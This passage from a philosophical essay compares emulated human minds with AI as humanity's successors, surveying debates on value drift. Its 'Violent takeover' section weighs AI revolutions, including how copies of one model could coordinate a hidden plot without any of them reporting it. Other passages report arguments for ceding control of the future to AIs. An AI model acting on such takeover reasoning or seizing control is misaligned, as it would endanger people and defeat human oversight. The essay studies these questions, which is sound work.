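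Hanson uses the similarity between human and AI value change to make AI look better. The cases about emulations can instead make human futures look worse. Many people assume that human descendants will turn out well without having examined the assumption, and they may be less sure after reading about proofreaders whose minds are edited and emulations that are rented out.

The comparison can even make people living today look dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, argues that value is fragile. For example, if future minds kept every human value except the dislike of boredom, they might repeat one perfect experience forever. Goals that lead to the same actions in daily life can also lead to very different ones in a mind with enormous power. Suppose Ann wants people to be happy, while Beth wants them to be happy in the real world. They would probably agree about hospitals,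 schools and holidays. But if both could rebuild the galaxy, Ann might fill it with people in perfect simulations, which would appall Beth.

In the essay that follows his reply to Hanson, Carlsmith points out that nothing in this argument is specific to AI. Some of his friends would be content with endless simulated bliss, so by Yudkowsky's standards they would also destroy nearly all value if they gained enough power. Someone who followed the argument to its end would trust only herself, and not even herself after reading a new book or falling in love. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks a great many humans would do far better than an AI that made paperclips. The argument therefore needs some limit, and whatever limit exempts other humans might also exempt some AIs.

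Hanson (2025) raises the issue again in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. By his paraphrase, one of the book's core arguments is that how evolution or training shaped a mind reveals little about what it will want in new circumstances. In that form, the argument would also apply to ems, and to biological grandchildren who grow up in a very different world. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that grandchildren begin with human brains, but then they would have to say how much a human brain protects against such change.

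Other writers question whether human values should be the standard. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that AIs should conform to human preferences, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that future AIs may on average live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. It describes current models as much nicer, more patient and more honest than people, but concedes that future AIs could be less nice, because developers will train them more for economic output and proportionally less for good character. If these writers are right, human control is a less reliable safeguard than it seems, though that doesn't make AI control safe.

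### Violent takeover

A person could be content for AIs to inherit the world in 500 years and still object if they killed her next year. Conversely, someone might expect no violence and still regret a future containing only ledgers. Carlsmith similarly separates keeping people alive from making the distant future good. He also points out that fear of difference is sometimes reasonable. If Bob likes to murder people, his neighbours can fear him without being prejudiced.

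Hanson distinguishes two kinds of AI revolution. In a mild one, AIs would seize only their own freedom. He thinks humans would lose little from this, because an AI earning subsistence wages, like an em, would hardly be worth owning. In a "grabby" revolution, a coalition of AIs and their allies would also take other people's property, and most humans might die. He accepts that this could happen but says any group with enough force might attempt it, with or without AI. The em cases support this to some extent, since Shulman's loyal clans would have human minds and could still fight a terrible war.

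A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that AIs are no more a natural coalition than smart people are. Smart people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they united, but they have never thought of themselves as one side. A violent plot also requires recruits, any of whom might report it. If 100 recruits each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. But copies of one AI model would probably all make the same choice, so the chance of discovery might stay close to 1%. The argument is therefore reassuring about a world with many different models, but much less so about a world in which one model does most of the work or a world full of Ediths.

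Barnett (2024), in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, also expects AIs to avoid violence. He thinks that even AIs whose goals differ from ours would campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade with humans, because this would be an easier way to get what they wanted. Owen Cotton-Barratt agreed that a surprise takeover of the world isn't very likely, but still thought it likely enough to deserve serious precautions. That seems right, since a takeover could kill everyone.

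### Accepting ems and AI

Hanson and Barnett come closest to accepting both. Barnett's posts are about AI, not ems, but his reasons would apply even more easily to ems. He thinks AIs will probably be conscious and will share many human ideas because they learn from human writing. He would give AIs some control of the future even if they had different values, as he would human children. He considers it arbitrary, from an impartial point of view, to favour "human values" over "AI values".

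This verdict assumes that the future's value depends on something AIs and ems can both have, such as happiness, satisfied preferences or descent from human culture, and that the particular tastes of people alive today carry no special weight. Supporters can add that every human generation dies and leaves the world to people with somewhat different values. Opponents can answer that parents and children share genes, an upbringing and many years of life together, so their values overlap far more than a person's and an AI's would. The em cases show that this overlap can disappear after enough copying and selection, but a hundred human generations take more than two thousand years, which leaves much more time to notice the change.

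The strongest objection depends on which feature the supporter has chosen. If she thinks descent is enough, she must accept Bostrom's disassembled minds, and hardly anyone would. If she thinks happiness or satisfied preferences matter, she can reject that world, but her acceptance of AI then depends on a guess about whether AIs have experiences or preferences that count. Barnett points out that AIs would be conscious on various views that treat consciousness as physical, but nobody has shown that any of these views is right.

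Barnett's critics have concentrated on other parts of his case. He argued that alignment would probably be fairly easy, because people could use each model to check a slightly cleverer one. Ryan Greenblatt replied that when researchers tried a similar chain of models, it helped with chess puzzles but not with judging ChatGPT's answers. Barnett's best evidence was GPT-4's thoughtful answers to unusual moral questions, but good answers have turned out to be a poor guide to how agents behave during long tasks. Emre Kaplan thought that a 2% better chance of utopia would be worth much more than reaching utopia ten years sooner, since the change to an AI world may be irreversible. Barnett objected that the same reasoning would have delayed the Industrial Revolution. But he said he probably wouldn't accept a 40-point rise in the chance of human extinction in return for a cure for ageing.

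Some people try to avoid the question by saying that no values are better than any others and that everyone should pursue their own. A comment on *Alignment and succession* argues that this leads to replacement by AI anyway, because researchers would satisfy their wish to build a powerful AI, and the AI would then satisfy its wish to take over.

### Rejecting both

Alexander most clearly dislikes both futures, and Hughes's remark about runaway AI suggests much the same view. Bostrom's case for controlling evolution also supports this view, at least for the worst em economies. Their views depend on the premise that friendship, play and similar goods matter for their own sake, so later minds' approval doesn't make up for losing them. This premise explains why many people would find the em bookkeepers and the AI bookkeeper equally sad.

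The main objection is that preventing such futures would take an alarming amount of power. In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson argues that descendants have always changed their values, even when their ancestors disapproved, and that AIs will do the same and win any conflicts with humans. To stop them, people would need powers over their descendants that no generation has ever had. He told Grace that a civilisation that insisted on such control would have to stay in its own solar system, because it couldn't supervise colonists around other stars, and would then slowly decay. He would rather have very strange descendants who spread through the universe.

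Hanson's worry about decay is speculative, but people who reject both futures still need to say how much change they would permit. Carlsmith offers them part of an answer, which is that a society could rule out the worst outcomes while leaving room for changes that people would endorse after reflection. In a discussion under *There are two moral worldviews*, a commenter suggested dividing up space according to how fast people are comfortable with change. That would suit people who want a slow life, as long as their faster neighbours left them alone. Hanson has since moved slightly closer to those who reject both futures, because he now also fears unplanned changes in human values, which he calls cultural drift, but he hopes that more competition will cure them.

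### Accepting ems but not misaligned AI

Many people would probably accept at least some ems and still reject misaligned AI. Caplan would welcome ems if they were possible, though mainly because he expects them to be docile. Even Hanson sees ems as "far more 'human'" than other kinds of AI, and he wrote in Quillette that they would ease many AI fears for people who agree with him. This is hard to reconcile with his parity argument, because if a mind's origin made no difference, ems would be no more reassuring than any other AI.

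A defender of this verdict has to believe that a human starting point gives some lasting protection. In Lantz's paraphrase, Grace suspected that AIs could have any values, while biology keeps humans within limits. Mowshowitz told Hanson that he would be mostly fine with a civilisation that filled the galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC. He thought something about physical, biological humans had kept their adaptations broadly acceptable to him. But neither Grace nor Mowshowitz was talking about ems, which have no bodies. If hunger, illness and childhood helped keep human values within bounds, copying only the brain might lose some of that protection.

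The em cases are the strongest objection to this verdict, because every em starts with the supposed protection and some still end up with nothing that a present-day person would value. The premise is therefore plausible for a newly scanned lawyer but much less so for the millionth round of her edited copies. A defender could judge each lineage by how far it has moved from its starting point, but might then have to admit that a kind AI that loved music was closer to her in values than a late em who cared only about ledgers.

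A more modest premise is that human minds are easier to predict. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* separates the average quality of a mind's values from the uncertainty about them. People have long experience of how much humans differ, but they are far less certain about future AIs, even if they expect them to be nicer on average. Suppose human values average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, AI values average 60 with a standard deviation of 40, and any score below 20 would be a disaster. If both follow bell curves, the chance of disaster is about 0.1% with a human and 16% with an AI. A person could therefore expect the AI to have better values and, without contradiction, still refuse to put it in charge.

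On this premise, the preference for ems is temporary. It would weaken if researchers learned to predict reliably what an AI will do when no one is checking, or if selection and editing made ems as hard to predict as AIs. With ems running at 1,000 times human speed, the second change might take only a few years.
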